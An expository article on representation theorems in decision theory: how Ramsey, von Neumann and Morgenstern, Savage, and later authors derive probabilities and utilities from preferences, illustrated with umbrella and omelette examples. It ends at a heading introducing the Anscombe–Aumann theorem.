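# Representation theorems: when an agent's choices imply beliefs and utilities

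## What a representation theorem claims

In decision theory, a representation theorem shows that if a person's ranking of her options obeys certain axioms, then some utility function and probability function together reproduce that ranking. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how much she values it, and the probability function gives each possibility a number for how likely she takes it to be. She ranks one option above another exactly when it has the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

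People's choices are easier to observe than their beliefs and desires, so a theorem that derives probabilities from preferences seems to offer a way to infer beliefs from behaviour. Economists use expected utility to predict choices, such as the demand for insurance. Philosophers, Frank Ramsey first among them, have used it to interpret people. Expected utility is older than the theorems. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 while a pauper may not, so the value of money to its owner differs from its amount. Ramsey sketched the first representation theorem in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler one in the 1940s, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard axioms for inferring beliefs and utilities together in 1954.

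### Acts, states and outcomes

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but would rather carry it than get wet.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | encumbered, dry | encumbered, dry |
| Leave the umbrella | wet | free, dry |

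Each column is a state, a full description of everything relevant to the choice that the agent is uncertain about. Here the weather is enough. Each entry is an outcome, which is what she ends up with. Each row is an act, a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella assigns "wet" to rain and "free, dry" to any other weather.

An agent's preference relation is her ranking of the options, written A ≽ B when she ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she is indifferent, written A ~ B; if only A ≽ B holds, she strictly prefers A. The classical theorems assume that the ranking is a weak order, which means it is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes two usual readings of a preference, either as a disposition to choose or as a judgement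 about which option is more worth choosing. Many economists count someone as preferring A only if she actually chose A when B was available. But the theorems need a ranking of far more options than anyone ever faces, so most of that ranking has to come from dispositions or judgements rather than actual choices.

The axioms constrain an agent's preferences only once it is settled what counts as the same outcome. Suppose a person prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. But a defender could remove the cycle by relabeling the first a as "a when the alternative is b" and the second as "a when the alternative is c". Thoma reports several proposals for blocking this move. John Broome would allow two outcomes to count as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other, while James Dreier would require some circumstance in which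 the agent does strictly prefer one. Savage wanted outcomes to include everything that might happen to the person, which would make the tables enormous. "Wet" in the umbrella table is a crude label by that standard, since the walker may mind getting wet less if she has dry clothes in her bag.

With a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome, the expected utility of an act A is

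EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)), summed over all states s,

where A(s) is the outcome of A in state s. Let the probability of rain be 0.6, and let the utilities be 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and dry, and 10 for free and dry. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Utility here is a measure of preference, of whatever kind. It need not be pleasure, and the person may be as altruistic as she likes.

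### Existence and uniqueness

A representation theorem reverses the earlier calculation by going from preferences to beliefs and utilities. The existence half of the theorem states that any preferences that obey the axioms have at least one representation, meaning a probability and a utility function such that EU(A) ≥ EU(B) if and only if A ≽ B. The uniqueness half states how many such representations there are.

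How much an agent's choices reveal about her beliefs depends almost entirely on whether the representation is unique. Suppose an observer knows only how the walker ranks the three outcomes and that she took the umbrella. With the utilities above, her choice fits a probability of rain of 0.6 or 0.9. It even fits 0.01 if she hates getting wet enough to carry the umbrella against a one per cent risk. Any probability above zero fits the choice with a suitable utility function, so the existence of a representation gives the observer almost no information about her belief. He needs to know more of her preferences and have a proof that they narrow the range of probabilities that fit.

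Some freedom in assigning utilities always remains, and it is harmless. The table below gives three sets of utilities for the walker's outcomes, with the probability of rain still at 0.6. The figures for U and W come from the encyclopedia.

| Utility function | Wet | Encumbered, dry | Free, dry | EU of taking | EU of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| V = 2U + 3 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 11 |
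| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

U, V and W all put the outcomes in the same order. U and V also lead to the same choice about the umbrella, and would do so for every other choice, because V is U doubled plus 3. Doubling every utility and adding 3 does the same to every expected utility, so the order of the acts doesn't change. Decision theorists call multiplying by any positive number and then adding any number a positive linear transformation. W is not a positive linear transformation of U, and it leads to the opposite choice about the umbrella.

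U and W differ in the relative sizes of their steps. The step from wet to encumbered is as large as the step from encumbered to free under both U (5 and 5) and V (10 and 10), but under W the second step is twice the first (4 against 2). Preferences among uncertain options reveal these ratios of differences, which stay the same when the zero and unit change. Such a change can alter the ratios of the utilities themselves. "Free, dry" is worth exactly twice "encumbered, dry" under U but less than twice under V, so the question of whether she likes it twice as much has no answer. We also can't compare one person's 10 with another's, since each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

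### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility from given probabilities

The simplest of these theorems, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, takes the probabilities as known. The agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and the setup doesn't need states. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella is the lottery "wet with probability 0.6, free and dry with probability 0.4". As Thoma points out, the probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief. Either way, the theorem applies only if they are already given.

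Write pL + (1 − p)N for the compound lottery that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The axioms are these:

1. Completeness. For any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
4. Independence. For any N and any p above zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

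Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that the agent would not accept any chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Critics reject independence more often than any other axiom.

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. This function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies the axioms.

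The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the walker's best outcome, free and dry, and 0 to her worst, wet. This fixes the scale's arbitrary zero and unit. She then chooses between being encumbered and dry for certain and a lottery that leaves her free and dry with probability q and wet with probability 1 − q. She prefers the lottery at q = 1 and the certain outcome at q = 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value in between. That value is her utility for being encumbered and dry. It is 1/2 for a walker with utilities U and 1/3 for a walker with utilities W, who minds the umbrella more relative to getting wet.

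One such number for each outcome is enough to rank every lottery. Suppose a lottery gives the first walker "encumbered, dry" with probability 0.5, "wet" with probability 0.3 and "free, dry" with probability 0.2. She finds "encumbered, dry" exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between "free, dry" and "wet", so by independence she is indifferent to replacing it with that gamble. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the chance of the best is 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.45, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the axioms imply that she prefers the larger chance. For the first walker, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1/2 and leaving it has 0.4, so she takes it. For the second walker, taking it has an expected utility of only 1/3, so she leaves it at home.

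### Ramsey: the probabilities too

The walker isn't told the probability of rain. If she has only her own opinion of it, an observer must already know that opinion to use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, and it may be what he wants to learn. Ramsey had found a way around this problem about twenty years earlier, in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. It was published in 1931, a year after his death, and few people discussed it until Savage's book came out.

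Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He thought it could not be the strength of a feeling, because people feel little about the things they take for granted. The obvious measure is then the odds at which a person will bet, but someone who values a second £40 less than the first will bet as if she were less confident than she is. So her utilities have to be measured first, and that seems to require known probabilities. Ramsey avoided this circularity by finding one proposition whose probability he could establish without knowing any utilities.

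It has to be what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the agent values anything. That a tossed coin lands heads will usually do. Offer the walker two bets with unequal prizes x and y. The first pays x on heads and y on tails; the second pays y on heads and x on tails. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in heads, b, must satisfy

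b · u(x) + (1 − b) · u(y) = b · u(y) + (1 − b) · u(x).

This rearranges to (2b − 1)(u(x) − u(y)) = 0. She is not indifferent between x and y, so b = 1/2, whatever their utilities are. Neutrality matters because it lets u(x) represent the value of x on both sides of the equation. If the proposition were "it rains" and the prizes were an umbrella and sunglasses, she would want the umbrella in the rain and the sunglasses in the sun, so her preference between the two bets would not show which weather she thought more likely.

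The coin can now serve as a measuring rod for utility. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the algebra. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "w on heads, z on tails" and "x on heads, y on tails". Both sides carry the same factor of one half, which drops out, and what remains is u(w) + u(z) = u(x) + u(y), or

u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z).

When an agent is indifferent between two coin bets, her indifference thus shows that two differences in utility are equal. Suppose the walker is indifferent between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £22 on heads and nothing on tails. Then going from £10 to £22 is worth as much to her as going from nothing to £10. Further bets of the same kind might extend the scale in equal steps of utility to £37, £56 and £80. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £80 has a utility of 1, the four sums in between have utilities of 0.2,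 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Only now does rain come in. Offer her a bet that pays £80 if it rains and nothing if it does not, and find the sure sum that she would just as soon have. Suppose it is £37. Then, with b now her degree of belief in rain,

u(£37) = b · u(£80) + (1 − b) · u(£0), so 0.6 = b · 1 + (1 − b) · 0,

and b is 0.6. An observer who had counted pounds in place of utilities would have divided 37 by 80, got 0.46, and concluded that she thought rain less likely than not. In general, if she is indifferent between a sure prize and a bet on a proposition, her degree of belief in it is

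(u(sure prize) − u(losing prize)) / (u(winning prize) − u(losing prize)).

The ratio has to be the same whichever prizes the observer uses, or no single number can represent the strength of her belief. A bet that pays £56 on rain and nothing otherwise should therefore be worth 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48 to her, so she should rank it between £22 and £37. Ramsey's axioms on preference are meant to ensure this kind of agreement.

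The example also assumes that £80 is worth as much to the walker in the rain as in the sun. Ramsey avoided this assumption by making his prizes whole "worlds", specified in every respect that the agent cares about, including the weather. This requires an experimenter who can offer such prizes and whom the subject believes, someone with "the power of the Almighty", as Ramsey put it. Richard Jeffrey and others have objected that a person who came to believe this of the experimenter would change many of her other beliefs, which are what the procedure is supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* compares this to a cold thermometer slightly cooling the hot liquid it is placed in. The thermometer's effect is negligible for most purposes, but the effect of believing in such an experimenter might not be. On a more technical point, Edward Elliott's *Ramsey without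 Ethical Neutrality* calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a replacement that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

### What "as if" means

Ramsey assumed that people act on their beliefs and desires roughly as the expected utility formula describes, and he used the formula to measure both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did without this assumption and derived the formula from axioms about preferences alone. Decision theorists therefore usually say that an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses "as if" she were maximising expected utility.

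The phrase describes the pattern of her preferences, not how she arrives at them. She need not calculate anything, and an encyclopedia article also called *Decision Theory* makes clear that she need not even have the concept of expected utility. The walker may look at the sky and follow her mother's advice. If her resulting preferences obey the axioms, the theorem applies to her as fully as to someone who calculates expected utilities. Similarly, a formula can correctly describe the path of a thrown ball although the ball computes nothing. Whether the probabilities in the representation are also the agent's own beliefs is a further question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record that several philosophers think they need not be.

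## Savage's theorem: beliefs and utilities from preferences among acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, as Ramsey had. Ramsey's prizes were whole worlds, which already included facts such as the weather. Savage instead separated outcomes from states and let any outcome occur in any state. An act can then give the same prize whether it rains or not, so he could compare bets on different events without first finding an ethically neutral proposition.

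### States and acts in the omelette

In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) retell Savage's omelette example with a cook named John. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies on the table.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
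| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

The outcomes include the saucer and the wasted eggs because John cares about them. His choice must not affect which state is true, and here it can't, since the egg is already good or rotten when he picks it up.

John's ranking of these three acts reveals little about his beliefs. If he breaks the egg straight into the bowl, he may be nearly certain that it is good, or he may hate washing saucers. Gaifman and Liu point out that preferences involving only finitely many events almost never determine the probabilities. Savage therefore asked for a ranking of far more acts. He let the states describe other things, such as the results of coin tosses, and he counted every function from states to outcomes as an act.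 John therefore has to rank even acts that no cook could carry out, such as one that gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and a five-egg omelette if it is good.

### The seven postulates

Below, f, g and h are acts, x and y are outcomes, and E and F are events, which are sets of states. The letter x also stands for the constant act that gives x in every state. The act fEh gives the same outcome as f in states in E and the same outcome as h in all other states. So xEy is a bet that yields x if E happens and y otherwise.

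P1 (weak order): ≽ is complete and transitive.

P1 requires indifference to be transitive, which rules out an agent who ignores small differences. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, describe an agent who wants to avoid a bad outcome but prefers one act to another only if it lowers the probability of that outcome by more than 0.75. She is indifferent between probabilities of 1 and 0.5, and between 0.5 and 0, yet she prefers 0 to 1.

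P2 (the sure-thing principle): fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Under P2, if two acts give the same outcomes outside an event E, their ranking does not depend on what those outcomes are. Suppose a coin toss decides what someone will drink. She likes coffee and tea equally but hates not knowing which she will get, so she wants heads to bring whichever drink tails brings. This violates P2, because her preference about heads depends on what she gets on tails.

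Savage motivated the sure-thing principle (P2) with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Richard Jeffrey and Judea Pearl later pointed out that this reasoning holds only if the purchase does not affect who wins. Many people's choices violate P2, most famously in Ellsberg's urn problem.

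P2 lets us define preference given an event E. We write f ≽_E g if fEh ≽ gEh for some h, and therefore, by P2, for every h. E is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given E, and the theorem assigns null events probability zero. But as *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* notes, the agent's preferences don't show whether she is certain that E won't happen or wouldn't care about anything if it did.

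P3 (monotonicity): if E is not null, then x ≽_E y if and only if x ≽ y.

P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every event she takes seriously. The walker who wants an umbrella in the rain and sunglasses in the sun violates P3 if the outcomes are "umbrella" and "sunglasses". Savage's remedy was to describe outcomes more fully. In another of his examples, a woman must choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket. The fuller outcomes are a refreshing swim with her friends and an afternoon on a shadeless beach with a new racket and nobody to play with, which she can rank the same way in every state.

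P4 (beliefs do not depend on the prize): if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xEy ≽ xFy if and only if x′Ey′ ≽ x′Fy′.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it is sunny, but would rather win an ice cream if it is sunny than if it rains. She prefers an ice cream to nothing in any weather, so she satisfies P3. But she violates P4, because we would infer from her bets for money that she thinks rain and sun equally likely, and from her bets for ice cream that she thinks sun more likely.

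P5 (non-triviality): x ≻ y for some outcomes x and y.

An agent who is indifferent between everything satisfies the other six postulates, but her preferences contain no information about her beliefs.

P6 (continuity) requires that if f ≻ g, then for any outcome x, the states can be divided into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i.

However good or bad x is, the agent can divide the states into pieces small enough that replacing an act's outcome with x on any one piece does not reverse her preference. Let f be £10, g be nothing, and x be death. If a coin is tossed enough times, she must prefer an act that kills her on one particular sequence of heads and tails and otherwise gives her £10 to getting nothing for certain. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, P6 rules out someone who would not accept any risk of death for £10. It also rules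 out an agent who cares only about what happens in one particular state, since one of the pieces must contain that state, however small the pieces are.

Under P7 (dominance), if f ≽_E g(s) for every state s in E, then f ≽_E g, and if g(s) ≽_E f for every s in E, then g ≽_E f.

Here g(s) is the outcome of g in state s, taken as a constant act. If f is at least as good as every outcome g might give, it is at least as good as g. To see what this excludes, suppose the state is a positive whole number and each number has probability zero. Act g pays s pounds in state s. Act f does the same in even-numbered states but pays £2 in odd ones. An agent adapted from an example by Harju and colleagues ranks acts by the limit, as n grows, of the probability that they pay more than £n. This limit is 1 for g, 1/2 for f and 0 for any fixed sum. She therefore prefers f to every sum that g could pay but prefers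 g to f, which violates the condition.

Peter Fishburn's 1970 textbook states P7 with strict preferences in the condition, which makes it look weaker than Savage's version. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn’s (1970) P7 Implies Savage’s (1954) P7*, proves that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6.

### From bets to a ranking of events

The proof begins by using bets to rank events by likelihood. Suppose John can choose between a bet that pays £10 if E happens and one that pays £10 if F happens, each paying nothing otherwise. If he prefers the bet on E, he presumably thinks E more likely. Savage therefore defined E as at least as likely as F if xEy ≽ xFy, where x ≻ y. P5 ensures that such a pair of outcomes exists, P4 ensures that the ranking doesn't depend on which pair is used, and P1 makes the ranking complete and transitive.

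If an event G overlaps neither E nor F, the ranking also makes "E or G" at least as likely as "F or G" exactly when it makes E at least as likely as F, as a ranking by probability should. A bet on "E or G" and a bet on "F or G" both pay x on G. By P2, changing that x to y in both bets does not affect John's preference between them, and the change turns them into bets on E and F.

These properties do not guarantee that a probability function fits the ranking. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of the events on five states that has all of these properties but agrees with no probability function. Adding P6 guarantees that such a function exists. Applied to bets, P6 implies that if E is more likely than F, the states can be divided into finitely many pieces so small that F together with any one of them is still less likely than E.

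### From the ranking to numbers

Suppose John is about to toss a coin three times and is indifferent between bets on any of the eight possible sequences. His probabilities for them are then equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/8. He would rather win £10 if the sixth egg is good than if the coin produces one of five listed sequences, but if six sequences are listed, he would rather bet on the coin. His probability that the egg is good is therefore between 5/8 and 6/8.

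More tosses narrow the range. If his answers are those of someone with a probability of 0.7, they look like this:

| Tosses | Sequences | The egg ranks between | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 and 6 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 and 12 | 0.6875 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 and 23 | 0.6875 | 0.7188 |
| 6 | 64 | 44 and 45 | 0.6875 | 0.7031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 716 and 717 | 0.6992 | 0.7002 |

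In general, if the event E ranks between k − 1 and k of the 2ⁿ sequences, then

(k − 1)/2ⁿ ≤ P(E) ≤ k/2ⁿ.

Each toss halves the width of the range. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, presents this as central to Savage's argument, with P(E) as the limit of k/2ⁿ as n grows. The probability is also unique, because any probability function that agrees with John's ranking must give each sequence 1/2ⁿ and therefore satisfy the same bounds, and only one number satisfies all of them.

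Bruno de Finetti and Bernard Koopman had both postulated that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely parts, but Savage thought P6 more intuitive and derived the equal parts from it. He split an event into C, D and a remainder, chosen so that adding the remainder to the less likely of C and D would make it at least as likely as the other. He then divided part of the remainder between C and D, leaving a new remainder no more likely than the part he had divided. Each repetition at least halves the remainder.

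P6 ensures that the remainder eventually becomes less likely than any given non-null event F. It allows the states to be divided into a finite number m of pieces, each less likely than F. If every remainder were at least as likely as F, then any given remainder would be at least as likely as one piece, the remainder before it as two pieces, the one before that as four, and so on, until some remainder was at least as likely as all m pieces together. That is impossible, because the pieces cover every state. After infinitely many steps, what is left over is therefore null, which gives Savage two equally likely halves. Halving repeatedly gives four parts, then eight, and so on, and these parts take the place of the coin sequences.

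### From numbers to utilities

Once events have probabilities, we can treat acts as lotteries. Breaking the egg into the bowl is a lottery that gives a six-egg omelette with probability 0.7 and no omelette with probability 0.3. Savage showed that an agent who obeys the postulates is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. He also showed that every lottery with finitely many outcomes corresponds to some act. The agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem supplies the utility function.

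Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, replace this detour with a direct construction. It measures utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, but with an event in place of a given probability. If John is indifferent between a five-egg omelette for certain and a bet that gives his best outcome if E happens and his worst if it does not, his utility for the five-egg omelette is P(E). Suppose this procedure gives the following numbers:

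| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| six-egg omelette | 1 |
| six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | 0.95 |
| five-egg omelette | 0.8 |
| five-egg omelette, saucer to wash | 0.75 |
| five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | 0.75 |
| no omelette, five good eggs wasted | 0 |

Now take the act of using the saucer. If the egg is good, it gives an outcome with a utility of 0.95. Replace this outcome with the best one on 95 per cent of the "good" states, measured by probability, and with the worst one on the rest. By P2, what happens when the egg is rotten has no bearing on the exchange, and Abdellaoui and Wakker prove that the same exchange rate of 0.95 applies within every non-null event. John is therefore indifferent to the replacement. Do the same on the "rotten" states with 0.75. The act has become a bet that gives the best outcome with probability

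0.95 · 0.7 + 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.89,

which is its expected utility. Every act with finitely many outcomes reduces to such a bet, and John already ranks bets by probability. Throwing the egg away comes to 0.765 and breaking it into the bowl to 0.7, so he reaches for a saucer. With these utilities he would break the egg straight into the bowl only if his probability that it is good were above 0.9375, and he would throw it away only if that probability were below 0.2.

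Some acts have infinitely many possible outcomes, such as a bet whose payment depends on the exact time at which the egg goes off. The expected utility of such an act is an integral rather than a sum, and the first six postulates do not guarantee that the agent ranks these acts by expected utility. P7 guarantees this by tying the value of each act to the values of its outcomes.

However, if utility had no upper limit, P7 could require an agent to rank one act at least as high as another that pays more in every state. Let g be an act with infinite expected utility, such as the St Petersburg lottery, where the prize doubles with every toss until the coin first lands heads. Let g⁺ be the same lottery with a small bonus in every state. The agent prefers g to any single prize that g⁺ could pay, so P7 requires g ≽ g⁺. A reader commenting on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* gives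 this as a reason to doubt P7. But Fishburn proved in 1970 that Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded, which rules this case out.

### The conclusion of the theorem

An agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability P and a utility function u such that, for all acts f and g,

f ≽ g if and only if ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s).

For an act that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ on events E₁, …, Eₙ, the integral is the sum P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ). The probability P is unique and defined for every set of states. The utility function u is bounded, not constant, and unique up to a positive linear transformation, so only its zero and unit are arbitrary. P is unique only under the assumption that each outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility may vary with the state, other probabilities fit the same preferences.

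The probability is finitely additive, meaning that P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F) whenever E and F do not overlap. Textbook probability theory extends this rule to infinitely many events. Savage, like de Finetti, did not require the extension, because he regarded it as sophisticated mathematics that a rational person need not grasp. Without it, a probability can behave oddly. Harju and colleagues use one on the positive whole numbers that gives 1/2 to the even numbers, 1/3 to the multiples of 3, and zero to every single number, even though the numbers together have a probability of 1. An extra axiom restores the textbook rule. It requires that if an agent prefers some act to a constant prize, and events A₁, A₂, … shrink to nothing, then for some i she still prefers the act when the prize is improved only if Aᵢ occurs.

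### P3 follows from the other postulates

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates. He called it remarkable that hundreds of researchers had studied and taught the system for more than sixty years without noticing this. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 is Redundant”*, corrected the note's wording of P5 and P6. The proof uses neither postulate, so the correction doesn't affect the result.

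A short argument shows that P7 can replace P3. Let x ≻ y, let E be a non-null event, and let yEx be the act that gives y on E and x elsewhere. Since x is at least as good as every outcome of yEx, P7 implies x ≽ yEx. The two acts differ only on E, so x ≽_E y. (If instead x ~ y, the same reasoning in both directions gives x ~_E y.) To show that x ≻_E y, suppose the agent were indifferent between x and y given E. She would then be indifferent between a bet on E and a bet on an impossible event. By P4, the same would hold for every other pair of prizes, so she would be indifferent between all outcomes given E and, by P7, between all acts given E. But then E would be null, contrary to the assumption.

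The result leaves the theorem just as demanding, since an agent who satisfies the other postulates still has to rank outcomes the same way in every non-null event. It also doesn't help anyone who considers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage's first six postulates are enough for those acts, and Abdellaoui and Wakker note that the redundancy disappears without P7. Harju and colleagues suggest that the redundancy went unnoticed partly because most courses teach the finite case. They also show that none of the other six postulates is redundant, by constructing preferences for each one that violate it and satisfy all the rest.

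### Ranking every act

With two states and six outcomes, there are 36 acts (functions from states to outcomes), but John can actually choose only three of them. Adding three coin tosses to the description gives 16 states and about 2.8 trillion acts. The theorem assumes that he has a definite preference between any two of these acts.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the assumption by arguing that adding hypothetical options need not change any of the agent's original preferences. This is true, but the agent still needs preferences about the new options, and she may have none. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* objects that people may be reluctant to compare events from very different realms, such as the election of a Republican president and a coin landing heads. The measuring procedure requires such a comparison, between the egg and the coin.

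Gaifman and Liu add that John works out his preference by asking himself how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, rather than by consulting a ranking in his head. This makes the enormous ranking more plausible, because a person with a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome could work out any part of it. But then the beliefs come first, and the theorem recovers beliefs that were used to produce the ranking. We have little reason to expect an agent without such beliefs to have a complete ranking.

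### Constant acts

Savage's proof also needs, for each outcome, an act that gives that outcome in every state. He did not list this among his postulates, but P3, P4 and P7 all refer to such acts. In the omelette example, one such act produces a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. The direct construction of utility requires the same impossible result, because it replaces a five-egg omelette with a six-egg omelette in states where the sixth egg is rotten.

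John can perhaps imagine this, but Gaifman and Liu object that he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that could really happen. They also give the example of a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city rather than take the train. If the flight leaves as usual, the outcome is that he arrives by plane at a certain time. A constant act would have to give him that outcome, or something he values exactly as much, in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly objects that Savage's framework forces an agent to consider things she takes to be impossible.

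Constant acts are a problem for the observer too. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) claims that one can check Savage's axioms by watching how a person ranks acts, with constant acts revealing her ranking of outcomes. But nobody can offer John an act that gives him a six-egg omelette whatever the condition of the egg. An observer can only ask him what he would choose and trust his answer.

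### Infinitely many states

P6 implies that every individual state is null, and so that there are infinitely many states, since finitely many can't all have probability zero. To see why each state must be null, suppose some state s were not. A bet on s would then be better than getting the losing prize for certain, so by P6 the states could be divided into pieces such that the bet on s was also better than a bet on any one piece. But one of the pieces contains s, and a bet on that piece is at least as good as a bet on s, which is a contradiction. The two-state omelette table therefore violates P6. It fits the theorem only if the states also specify the results of a coin that John could toss forever, or of something equally divisible.

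This weakens the case for treating all seven postulates as requirements of rationality. Transitivity is a plausible norm for an agent's preferences, but P6 also requires the world to contain enough distinguishable events. In another comment on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, someone asks what it could mean to say that the world ought to satisfy P6. If it can't mean anything, the theorem shows what rational preferences look like when there are enough such events, but leaves open whether someone facing a small decision must have probabilities at all.

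### Gaifman and Liu's weaker assumptions

Savage's halving procedure ends by combining infinitely many events into one, so the collection of events has to be closed under infinite unions. Savage called this requirement peculiar in a theory whose probabilities are only finitely additive, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by splitting an event into two main parts and a remainder, splitting each main part in the same way, and continuing for as many levels as they need. They shrink all the remainders together until their total is tiny compared with every main part, and then add it to one of the parts, so they don't need an infinite process to eliminate each remainder. The result is an "almost uniform" division, in which no r parts together are more likely than any r + 1. Savage had already proved that a unique probability follows if such divisions exist with arbitrarily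 many parts.

The weaker assumption has a small drawback. In Savage's system, every event has a part with exactly half its probability, whereas Gaifman and Liu's guarantees only parts with probabilities as close to half as one likes. Their system needs only countably many events, as many as there are whole numbers, while Savage's needs at least as many as there are points on a line. Gaifman and Liu also construct a case in which no event has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the agent has no fair coin, but her preferences still determine a unique probability.

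Abdellaoui and Wakker credit Igor Kopylov with showing in 2007 that Savage's analysis works without infinite unions. Their own version also replaces P6 with two weaker conditions. Under the first, there is no infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally likely, non-null events. Under the second, if improving an act's outcome on some event would change the act from worse than another act g to better than g, then making that improvement on only some part of the event would make the act exactly as good as g. These conditions allow finitely many states, but only if the states are equally likely and the outcomes have just two levels of utility.

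Gaifman and Liu's other result deals with constant acts. In an earlier paper, *Context-dependent Utilities*, they had described the transfer of outcomes from state to state as often "miraculous", and their solution is to stop requiring it for most outcomes. Savage's derivation of probabilities uses only two prizes, so two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other. Let these be receiving £10 and receiving nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0. To measure a six-egg omelette, leave it where it can occur. Compare "a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, nothing otherwise" with "£10 on some part B of the states in which the egg is good, nothing otherwise". If John is indifferent when B has a probability of 0.42, and his probability that the egg is good is 0.7, then

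u(six-egg omelette) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6.

Nobody has to imagine making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg.

This result, however, covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage had considered that restriction, observing that the length of a human life, rounded to the nearest microsecond, takes only finitely many values, and that a similar argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all practical affairs. He rejected the conclusion because infinite sets greatly simplify applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's aim was philosophical. A theory of what a person's probabilities are has to cover the choices a person could face, and these involve finitely many options and outcomes.

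They seem right about that, and their version requires John to imagine much less. It still requires infinitely many events, two prizes available in every state, and a ranking of every act made by cutting up other acts and recombining the pieces. Nobody will ever offer him most of those acts.

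## When different beliefs fit the same choices: Anscombe–Aumann and Jeffrey–Bolker

Savage needed infinitely many states because he measured probabilities against a long series of coin tosses, which he had to build into the states themselves. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the task by offering the agent lotteries whose probabilities she already knows. Their theorem works with as few as two states, and its short proof shows where her probabilities come from. Those probabilities depend on an assumption about her utilities that her choices among acts can't confirm.

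### Anscombe and Aumann: acts that yield lotteries

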